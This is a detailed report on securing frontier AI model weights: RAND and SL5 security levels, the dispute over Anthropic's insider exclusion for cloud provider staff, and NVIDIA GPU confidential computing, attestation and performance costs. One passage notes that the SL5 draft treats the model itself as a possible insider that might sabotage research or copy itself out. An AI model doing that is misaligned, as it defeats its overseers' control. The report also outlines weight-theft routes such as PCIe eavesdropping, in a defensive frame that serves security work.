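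Confidential Containers can check that a container image carries the right signature, which meets part of the condition on code. The model owner is responsible for the audit, which could be the harder part. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. Securing them, or building a replacement, would take "a very significant effort".

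SL4 also requires the weights to be kept in a physically separate set-up, which no enclave can provide. RAND considers any cloud service insecure at this level unless the model owner's hardware has at least its own room. It suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, though a "more boutique service" might. A pod on a server shared with other customers, as is normal in a public cloud, would not qualify however well its enclave worked.

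For SL5, RAND would keep the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without ever releasing them. The new device would store the weights and could run and fine-tune the model, but couldn't output the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so they wouldn't depend on signed code alone, and a tamperproof casing would protect the device from advanced physical attacks. RAND knew of no such device and concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies still doesn't reach that level.

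### What the SL5 Standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, has begun to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers measures that take years to prepare, such as new chips and buildings. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

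The draft applies to a company's internal work on its models, on a network with no outside connections. It does not describe how to sell access to a model from a public cloud. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", the draft's term for isolated networks that are each inside a single facility. These are different from the hardware enclaves discussed so far.

Thiergart and colleagues want each AI accelerator to be its own security domain. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it only after blocking the host's access to the relevant memory. The host could not override this block. The accelerator would also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, run only signed code, and protect its computing cores and memory from tampering.

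This would remove the central processor (CPU) from the trusted computing base, whereas current products leave it in. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave on the CPU, as Thiergart and colleagues note. An attacker who broke that enclave could also undermine the GPU's protection. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as evidence that an accelerator can do without a trusted CPU. Confidential containers run in a CPU enclave by definition, so they depend on the component that the draft would remove from the trusted base.

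Signing each piece of code would not be enough, because a hostile host could run small, owner-approved operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say current products lack a defence against this. They suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations, or that the owner could merge many operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data. It is unclear whether either approach would suit the training and study of large models, or whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

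The draft's facility requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Entrances have two interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. Racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The company's own security chief would certify the building, and the draft does not settle how much assurance this would provide.

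Five sensitivity levels determine how closely a company vets and monitors each employee. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that private background checks are enough against this attacker, and say companies may need the government's help.

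The draft also counts the model as a possible insider, because a misaligned or compromised AI might sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat. IBM's threat model has no equivalent, because a chip layout can't act.

### How experts rank confidential computing

Gekker and colleagues asked which projects would most improve AI security, and "secure and production-ready" confidential computing for weights, code and other key components ranked fourth out of 68. They started with five interviews and a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The experts expanded the list to 68 projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

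The researchers converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 4 counts as 10 and a 5 as 100. Confidential computing averaged 42.73, compared with 46.89 for the top project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Not everyone rated every project, and an average of 42.73 would fit eleven ratings, four 5s and seven 4s ((4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.73). If those were the ratings, nobody who rated confidential computing gave it less than a 4. The experts also agreed more closely about it than about any of the other 19 projects with detailed scores in the paper.

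Of those 20 projects, however, confidential computing had the lowest cost-effectiveness, at 0.02. The researchers calculated this as

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work. The formula lowers the scores of projects in crowded fields, so one that nine groups already pursue scores a tenth of what it would if nobody did. Microsoft is already working with OpenAI on confidential computing for AI models, and Amazon is working with Anthropic. The low score therefore reflects the value of starting one more project, and is little help in deciding whether a model owner should use the technology.

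The researchers recruited a small panel through professional networks. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which worked with Anthropic to write the design guide for confidential inference. They disclosed their interests, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. RAND's interviews two years earlier also found strong agreement on the subject, so the high ranking is less likely to be due only to who was on the panel.

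The experts judged importance by what the technology could do once fully developed. A separate project to build a tamper-proof "secure weight module", much like the device RAND proposed for SL5, ranked eighth. Gekker and colleagues justify the module by arguing that existing enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. An enclave depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would replace those components with a single device that has very few functions, but it is probably several years from production.

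### Four kinds of insider

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. "Insider" can refer to four groups with very different access, but IBM's chip-design study names only the cloud provider and treats it as a single party.

The model owner's staff have the most direct access to the weights. IBM's study assumes the chip design firm's engineers can be trusted, whereas RAND treats the model owner's employees as possible attackers from SL3 upwards. Defences against employees also help against outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and would require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. An enclave can't replace these rules, because the owner's staff decide which code it will accept.

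Employees of chip and firmware vendors could compromise an enclave without entering the data centre. IBM's study does not list them as a threat, and its protection depends on AMD's hardware. Such trust is normal in the field. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, assumes that all the hardware and software behind the enclave is correctly designed and built. Someone at a vendor who planted a flaw there would defeat the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other defence, and they want chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. But they also want accelerators to accept any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, which still requires trusting the people who control the signing keys.

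Confidential containers exist mainly to stop one kind of insider, the cloud provider's remote administrators, who control the host and hypervisor. The provider's own interests may also conflict with the customer's. *TEEMATE* (2024), a study of faster confidential containers, gives the example of Samsung using Amazon's cloud.

The provider's technicians can open the server, swap parts or attach a device. IBM's study covers them only because it treats the whole provider as untrusted, and hardware vendors exclude some or all of the attacks these technicians could carry out. RAND's SL4 bars all third parties from the weights and from the protected set-up around them. The SL5 draft would admit outside technicians only with a fully vetted escort.

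RAND gives a "company employee" as its example of an insider at SL3, but does not say whether that includes people who work for the company's cloud provider. The same question later led to a dispute over Anthropic's security policy.

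## Do the cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic promises to protect its model weights from some kinds of attackers, but since May 2025 it has excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that promise. If the term means only Anthropic's own staff, the promise still covers theft by employees of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude. If it also includes those companies' employees, the promise doesn't cover many of the people confidential containers are supposed to keep away from the weights.

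The exclusion also weakens the promise against outside criminals, who often break in with an insider's stolen credentials.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

The promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's five security levels. In version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

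Anthropic's scope covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. Anthropic left out states that target it specifically. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit previously unknown flaws.

A footnote to "internal employees" divided insiders into two groups. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders only. "Sophisticated" refers to access rather than skill, so if a provider's staff count as insiders, a technician who can log in to a server that processes model weights is a sophisticated one.

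Earlier versions of the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" on its list of policy versions. It made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic gave two reasons for it. The first was that the main danger at this level was that many people might get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which a widely shared jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. The second was that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The second reason depends on who counts as an insider, because a larger group would contain more potential thieves.

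The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's systems. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it carried out the standard, partners have to match the company's security controls, including access approvals, audit logs, penetration testing and "insider threat protections". The report lists attacks on cloud providers among the possible routes to the weights, but its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and the coercion of employees, not tampering with a server in a data centre.

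### The case that Anthropic was breaking its promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there in November 2025. He starts from the premise that an AI company's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams, and its policy made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers could use Claude in many of these providers' regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centres. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there or entry logs that the provider could not alter.

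A senior executive could therefore give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. The team might alter a few access records or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited the design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which describes the measures needed to prevent this, and observed that most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

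He also considered whether the providers might fall under the exception for about ten highly capable non-state groups. He thought they didn't, because someone who already controls the building doesn't need a novel chain of unknown software flaws. Counting Amazon and Google as such groups would also make it hard to keep the list to about ten.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which the company carried out despite the enormous consequences of getting caught.

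The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on Twitter that the risk to Microsoft's market value from getting caught far exceeded any possible gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10), so the theft would pay on average only if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value (0.03 / 0.10). Hodak replied that such a calculation didn't apply, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony, would send executives to prison and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies, as at Volkswagen.

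In a postscript, Habryka suggested that the new agreement to host Claude at Microsoft had made matters worse, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than the other two. He gave no evidence for this and said he was not confident of it.

He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and he thought it would be fine for the company not to defend against its largest American competitors, as long as it said so. But he complained that the policy promised something Anthropic wasn't doing.

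### Anthropic's answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". The company had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

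These two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard excludes the attacker Habryka described. But in that case, a reader learns little about that attacker from the first answer.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, also replied mostly about scope. He told Habryka that the May 2025 change put the scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the providers had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

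Karnofsky also defended treating a partner's staff as insiders. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against, no matter who employs them, and that a company already has selfish reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of insider threats he thought was closer to his reading. At this level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves would contain that threat, and he did not think a provider's executives added much to it.

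Habryka replied that he had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none outside Anthropic shared this reading. They had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean 50 to 100 people, while he estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected Anthropic's staff to outnumber the outsiders.

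Habryka was counting everyone who could reach a machine that processes the weights, which is how the footnote was worded, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky agreed that the footnote did not match what he had meant, and said he had asked around and still did not know why.

The table shows how each reading treats someone at a provider who joins a corporate espionage team.

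| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Provider employee who can reach the machine but has no permission to access the weights | Provider employee with permission to access the weights | People excluded from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's staff | Covered by the promise | Covered | 50 to 100, by Habryka's estimate |
| Anyone who can reach the machine | Not covered | Not covered | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate |
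| Anyone with permission to access the weights | Covered | Not covered | No figure; mostly Anthropic's staff, by Karnofsky's estimate |

Karnofsky clarified that the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop included provider employees who can touch a server but have no permission to access the weights. Habryka concluded that this put the company back in violation. Karnofsky disagreed. He believed that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees, and guessed that someone who could log in to the same machine would find it quite difficult to take the weights. He added that he was not confident of this, that the judgement was not his to make, and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

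Habryka has the better case on the wording of the 2025 policy. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees". The policy's list of basic safeguards also puts the insider-risk programme under "workforce" and deals with vendors separately. Karnofsky's broader meaning is reasonable in security work, but a reader could hardly have guessed it from the policy.

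### The 2026 policy

Habryka had proposed that Anthropic write an explicit exception for the large cloud providers or, failing that, replace the word "insider" or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version, and that the dispute had made him doubt whether the policy should contain so much detail.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, doesn't define an insider or name any hosting provider. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the policy doesn't repeat the earlier list of attackers that those protections should stop.

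The word "insiders" now appears mainly in the passages on AI that can automate research. In them, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent "malicious employees and other insiders" with the greatest access from using a model to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to employees and contractors, including the chief executive. This is stricter than the 2025 policy, but it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. It also mostly concerns misuse of a model inside the company. "Other insiders" must include some people who are not employees, but Anthropic mentions only contractors.

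Another of these recommendations is more relevant to cloud providers. For the most capable models, Anthropic proposes security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, to protect against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and host Claude, so if they joined such a regime, the recommendation would come close to the exception that Habryka proposed. That would still be a poor reason for a model owner to relax its precautions, since a company's membership is weak evidence of what one of its technicians might do.

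In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund find that the rewritten policy keeps existing protections but weakens commitments to stronger security in future. RAND's SL4 now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. They approve of the new public risk reports, but point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

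The exclusion remains, though its definition does not. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of one of those reports, notes that ASL-3 still covers corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers. It also expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. This qualifies Clinton's assurance, because providers may all face the same requirements but start from different levels of security.

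By early 2026, 11 other companies had frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. They do not all face the same question about provider staff. Google owns Google DeepMind and runs its data centres, so the technicians there work for the same corporate group as the researchers. OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from Microsoft and others, so its position is closer to Anthropic's.

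### What attestation could settle

Only Anthropic can resolve the part of this dispute that is about definitions. It could state whether a provider's technicians and executives are insiders, and whether "access" means access to the machine or permission to access the weights.

Both sides had little evidence on the separate question of whether a provider's staff can read the weights. Habryka reasoned from what data centres usually do and assumed that Anthropic had no special arrangements. Clinton could not describe the arrangements, and Karnofsky gave his impression.

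Attestation could provide better evidence. If Anthropic served Claude from confidential containers, its key broker's records would show which machines had received the key and what software each had started. An independent auditor could check the signed reports without publishing anything about the contracts. If a provider sent a copy of the model to a server without a genuine enclave, that server would get only ciphertext.

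Attestation records would not show who had entered the building. An attestation report identifies a processor and its software, and a genuine processor can still produce a valid report while someone attaches a device to the memory beside it. Attestation could therefore resolve much of the question about remote administrators, but Habryka's main scenario involves a team with physical access to the machine. Attestation also cannot show whether an executive would order the theft.

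It also matters who vouches for the hardware. One participant in the discussion argued that physical access to a server room does not give access to customers' data, and cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. Amazon designed Nitro so that no employee can read what customers run on it, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. This is good evidence that Nitro protects against a lone administrator at Amazon. It is weaker evidence that Nitro protects against a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership, because the suspected company also builds and updates the system.

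When a confidential virtual machine runs on an AMD or Intel processor, the chip maker signs the attestation report. The chip maker does not run the data centre, so the cloud provider cannot simply issue a false report. But Anthropic also runs Claude on AI chips that Amazon and Google design. If the provider signs the attestation for its own chip, the model owner has to trust the provider to report truthfully.

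## Does the protection reach the GPUs that hold the weights?

IBM's chip-design study ran only on ordinary processors (CPUs), whose enclaves protect CPU memory. Large AI models do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators, which have their own memory. When a service starts, the server copies the weights into GPU memory, where they stay while the model is in service. An enclave on the CPU alone would protect the weights only until they reached the GPU.

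*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, explains why a deployed model is an attractive target. During training, the weights change constantly and sit in a few closely managed clusters, but once the model is finished they stay fixed, and copies run for long periods on rented hardware in many places. Attackers who can capture only fragments at a time can therefore keep collecting them until they have the whole model.

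NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), early users got the mode in July 2023 and general access followed in February 2024. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has it too. In both generations, the mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel CPU.

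### From storage to GPU memory

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, took a close look at the H100's confidential mode at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Their account and NVIDIA's white paper give the following path for the weights, once the encrypted file is on the provider's storage:

1. The inference program in the CPU enclave fetches the file, gets the key from the key broker and decrypts the weights. They are now readable inside the enclave.
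2. The GPU can't read the enclave's memory. NVIDIA's driver, which also runs in the enclave, therefore encrypts the weights again with a key that it shares with the GPU. It puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as GPUs. It checks the data for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides count the messages, so the host can't pass off an old one as new.
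4. The GPU's computing cores read the decrypted weights from this region. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading it.
5. If the model needs several GPUs, they exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

| Location | Encrypted? | What keeps the host out | What attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Yes | The host has no key | Not the storage itself, only the enclave that asks for the key |
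| CPU enclave | Yes | Encryption and access rules | The CPU and the software in the virtual machine |
| PCIe | Yes | Encryption | The GPU at the other end |
| GPU memory | No on Hopper; sources disagree about Blackwell | Access rules | The GPU's firmware and settings |
| NVLink | No on Hopper; yes on Blackwell | On Hopper, one virtual machine has all the connected GPUs and switches; on Blackwell, encryption as well | Each GPU |

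The GPU needs its own attestation because the CPU's report can't show whether the connected GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU's report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. A program in the CPU enclave compares these measurements with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates. The model owner needs both reports before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and someone who could forge either report would defeat the check.

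Skipping attestation is risky because the owner might not notice that an NVIDIA GPU is in developer mode. This mode encrypts data as usual but leaves the performance counters readable, which can reveal what a program is doing. A GPU in the normal confidential mode runs nothing until the user or the attestation software marks it as ready. In developer mode it is marked as ready from the start, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). Attestation would fail in this mode, which would alert the owner.

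### Why the link needs encryption

*Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that an attacker can reconstruct a model from unencrypted PCIe traffic. The researchers rebuilt three image-recognition models from the traffic to three NVIDIA consumer GPUs, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. On 10,000 test images, the rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals.

The attackers needed access to the PCIe traffic but didn't have to interfere with the model or the software running it. They had to do a great deal of reverse engineering, because NVIDIA's software and data formats were undocumented. They also had to pick out the relevant packets and put them in the right order.

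The stolen models were tiny by today's standards. With a large language model, most of the weights cross the link when the service starts, so an eavesdropper would have to record then or wait for a restart. This is a small obstacle for a cloud provider, which can restart a server whenever it likes. On a Hopper or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, the same recording would contain encrypted weights.

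### Two ways to join an accelerator to an enclave

NVIDIA's approach is an example of what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call native support, in which the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In one version, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, so the CPU forwards ciphertext and needs no enclave. In the other, a program on the CPU decrypts the weights first, as in the path above, so both chips need enclaves.

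The second version depends on a trusted CPU, and the draft SL5 standard is intended to remove that dependence. Gu and colleagues point out that on the H100, the CPU enclave handles the data first and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

Without native support, an owner can bridge the CPU enclave to an accelerator that has no enclave of its own. Either the hardware allows only the enclave to use the accelerator, or the owner treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Data crosses the link unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". It may be enough against a remote administrator, but someone who can record the PCIe traffic would be in much the same position as the Hermes researchers.

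The guide's example of native support is the H100. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which NVIDIA's protections don't cover. For each chip, a model owner would need to find out whether it has native support or a bridge, whether the link is encrypted, and who signs the attestation. The owner can infer little about the other chips from a good answer for one. Jain and colleagues note that a single machine or accelerator outside the enclave breaks the chain of protection.

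### Protected memory is not always encrypted memory

The H100 stores model weights unencrypted in its memory and protects them by controlling who can read that memory. Descriptions of confidential GPUs often call this memory "protected", which is easy to mistake for "encrypted".

The weights are left unencrypted in GPU memory partly because the GPU reads them every time it produces output, and Jain and colleagues argue that decrypting them on each read would be too slow. Another reason is that the memory is hard to reach. Data centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package to probe the memory as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Such an attack also falls outside the threat model.

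Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU enclaves, says the B100 does. Jain and colleagues say that neither Hopper nor Blackwell does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and NVLink traffic. They also did not set out to check the security.

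NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether the B200 encrypts its memory. Its white paper mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the same passage also covers Hopper, whose memory isn't encrypted, so it can't be taken literally. The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with memory chips outside the processor, but not for the B200. The B200's memory is probably unencrypted, and a model owner should plan on that basis.

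This makes little difference for a host administrator as long as the GPU's access rules work, but it could make a large difference for an attacker who can probe the hardware or get around the firmware. Jain and colleagues argue that such an attacker could still recover readable weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

### Models that need several GPUs

The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, so its weights alone would fill five H100s, and it would need more memory for its working data.

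Hopper's confidential mode for multiple GPUs assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine. It encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. While a model is answering requests, the weights stay in place and NVLink carries mainly intermediate results, which can still be sensitive. NVIDIA also warns that this mode can't replace its encryption keys without restarting the virtual machine. An attacker with administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break it.

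Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA described this for up to eight GPUs in an August 2025 white paper, but release notes from the same month still listed a temporary limit of one B200 per confidential virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

Eight GPUs may still be too few for the largest models. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, or about 1.46 terabytes on eight. A model with a trillion weights would fit at one byte per weight but not at two. A model that doesn't fit has to run on several servers, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that normally make this fast, so the data has to pass through the CPU on each server. The owner also has to encrypt the network traffic, because Confidential Containers don't.

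NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every connection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same speed as without encryption. NVIDIA says the rack is "now in full production", but a given cloud provider may not offer it with confidential mode switched on.

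### What the host can still see

Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues worked out how it behaves by intercepting messages and changing the open parts of the driver. They first tested how much the host could read of the H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share of fields that returned a nonzero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The purpose of most of these fields is not public, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to be accessible.

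They then examined six routes for data between the CPU enclave and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the host could read some metadata, such as each command's position in the queue. A hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing this metadata. The time a transfer took could also reveal its approximate size.

None of these leaks exposed model weights. But weights and user data travel through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, so the researchers could not check that route. They assume that everything on it is encrypted, as NVIDIA's design requires. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that the company encrypt the remaining unencrypted information and disguise the timing.

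Attackers might also get in through the provider's maintenance tools. Servers contain a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the machine remotely, and it normally has access to everything in the machine. NVIDIA says that on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, this computer can read only basic information about the card's health. The mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port.

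### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a server with Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode and kept everything else the same. The table shows how much confidential mode reduced the number of tokens (words or parts of words) produced per second and, for training, how much it increased the time taken.

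| Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with standard serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with modified serving software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 with answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 with answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training | 8 | 10 to 13%; 24% for one model trained with 8-bit numbers |

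The computing itself was hardly any slower. Much of the slowdown came from sending commands to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer because of the encryption. In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step, which added one token to each of eight answers. That should add about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds), and the measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Combining the commands into one package avoids most of this delay, and in a simplified test it reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

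The 34 to 39% loss has a different cause. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each new token to be copied back to the CPU, whereas serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU works on the next token. Moving the copying to a separate thread fixed this, but the main serving programs did not yet include that change as standard.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It occurs mostly during prompt processing, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, so it matters less when the answer is long. Hopper figures don't include this slowdown because Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink.

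Loading the model is also much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. A 400-gigabyte model split evenly over eight GPUs puts 50 gigabytes on each. If all eight load at once, loading takes about 14 seconds instead of one, which hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks.

Jain and colleagues cite a higher slowdown, 10 to 20%, from earlier work, but that figure is for latency, the time a user waits, whereas most of the B200 figures measure total output. The two can differ considerably even within one test. With 32 simultaneous requests to a model called Nemotron, Asad and Grunseid found that output fell by 2.4%, while the wait for the first token rose by 8.4% (from 718 to 778 milliseconds). Confidential mode's effect on performance also depends on the hardware, the serving software and the length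 of the answers, so no single percentage describes it.

NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell in its own tests of the model Qwen 3.5. NVIDIA has an interest in that result, but it fits the better-configured cases in the table. The 3% for eight GPUs is also close to IBM's 2.05% for chip design, which likewise compares confidential with ordinary virtual machines. A model owner who sets up the software well therefore has little reason to reject the protection because of speed, at least for inference. The benchmark didn't measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machines take.

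### NVIDIA's reference design

NVIDIA combines these GPUs with Confidential Containers in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. "AI factory" is its term for a data centre that runs AI models. Each pod's virtual machine has a stripped-down operating system and an attached Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking evidence from the CPU and the GPU, and it can pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.

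NVIDIA's design is partly meant for companies that want to run someone else's proprietary model on their own servers. In that case, the possible thief is the model owner's customer rather than a cloud provider. NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by "the infrastructure owner" the biggest risk for model providers, and says its design never exposes the model to the host in readable form.

This claim is well founded for the owner's software and remote administrators if the enclaves work as designed, but it is less certain for the owner's technicians. The white paper promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as interposers on the PCIe link or the CPU's memory, but NVIDIA's threat model for encrypted models on Confidential Containers excludes all physical attacks. An infrastructure owner has physical access by definition, so NVIDIA's promise is broader than its threat model supports.

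### How widely model owners use it

By September 2025, customers could rent H100s with confidential mode from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, but no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in that mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most AI inference still ran without confidential computing, which they attributed to its effect on latency.

Published tests also tend not to involve real services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of language models offered as cloud services, including 50 on defences of all kinds. Researchers had evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as attacks.

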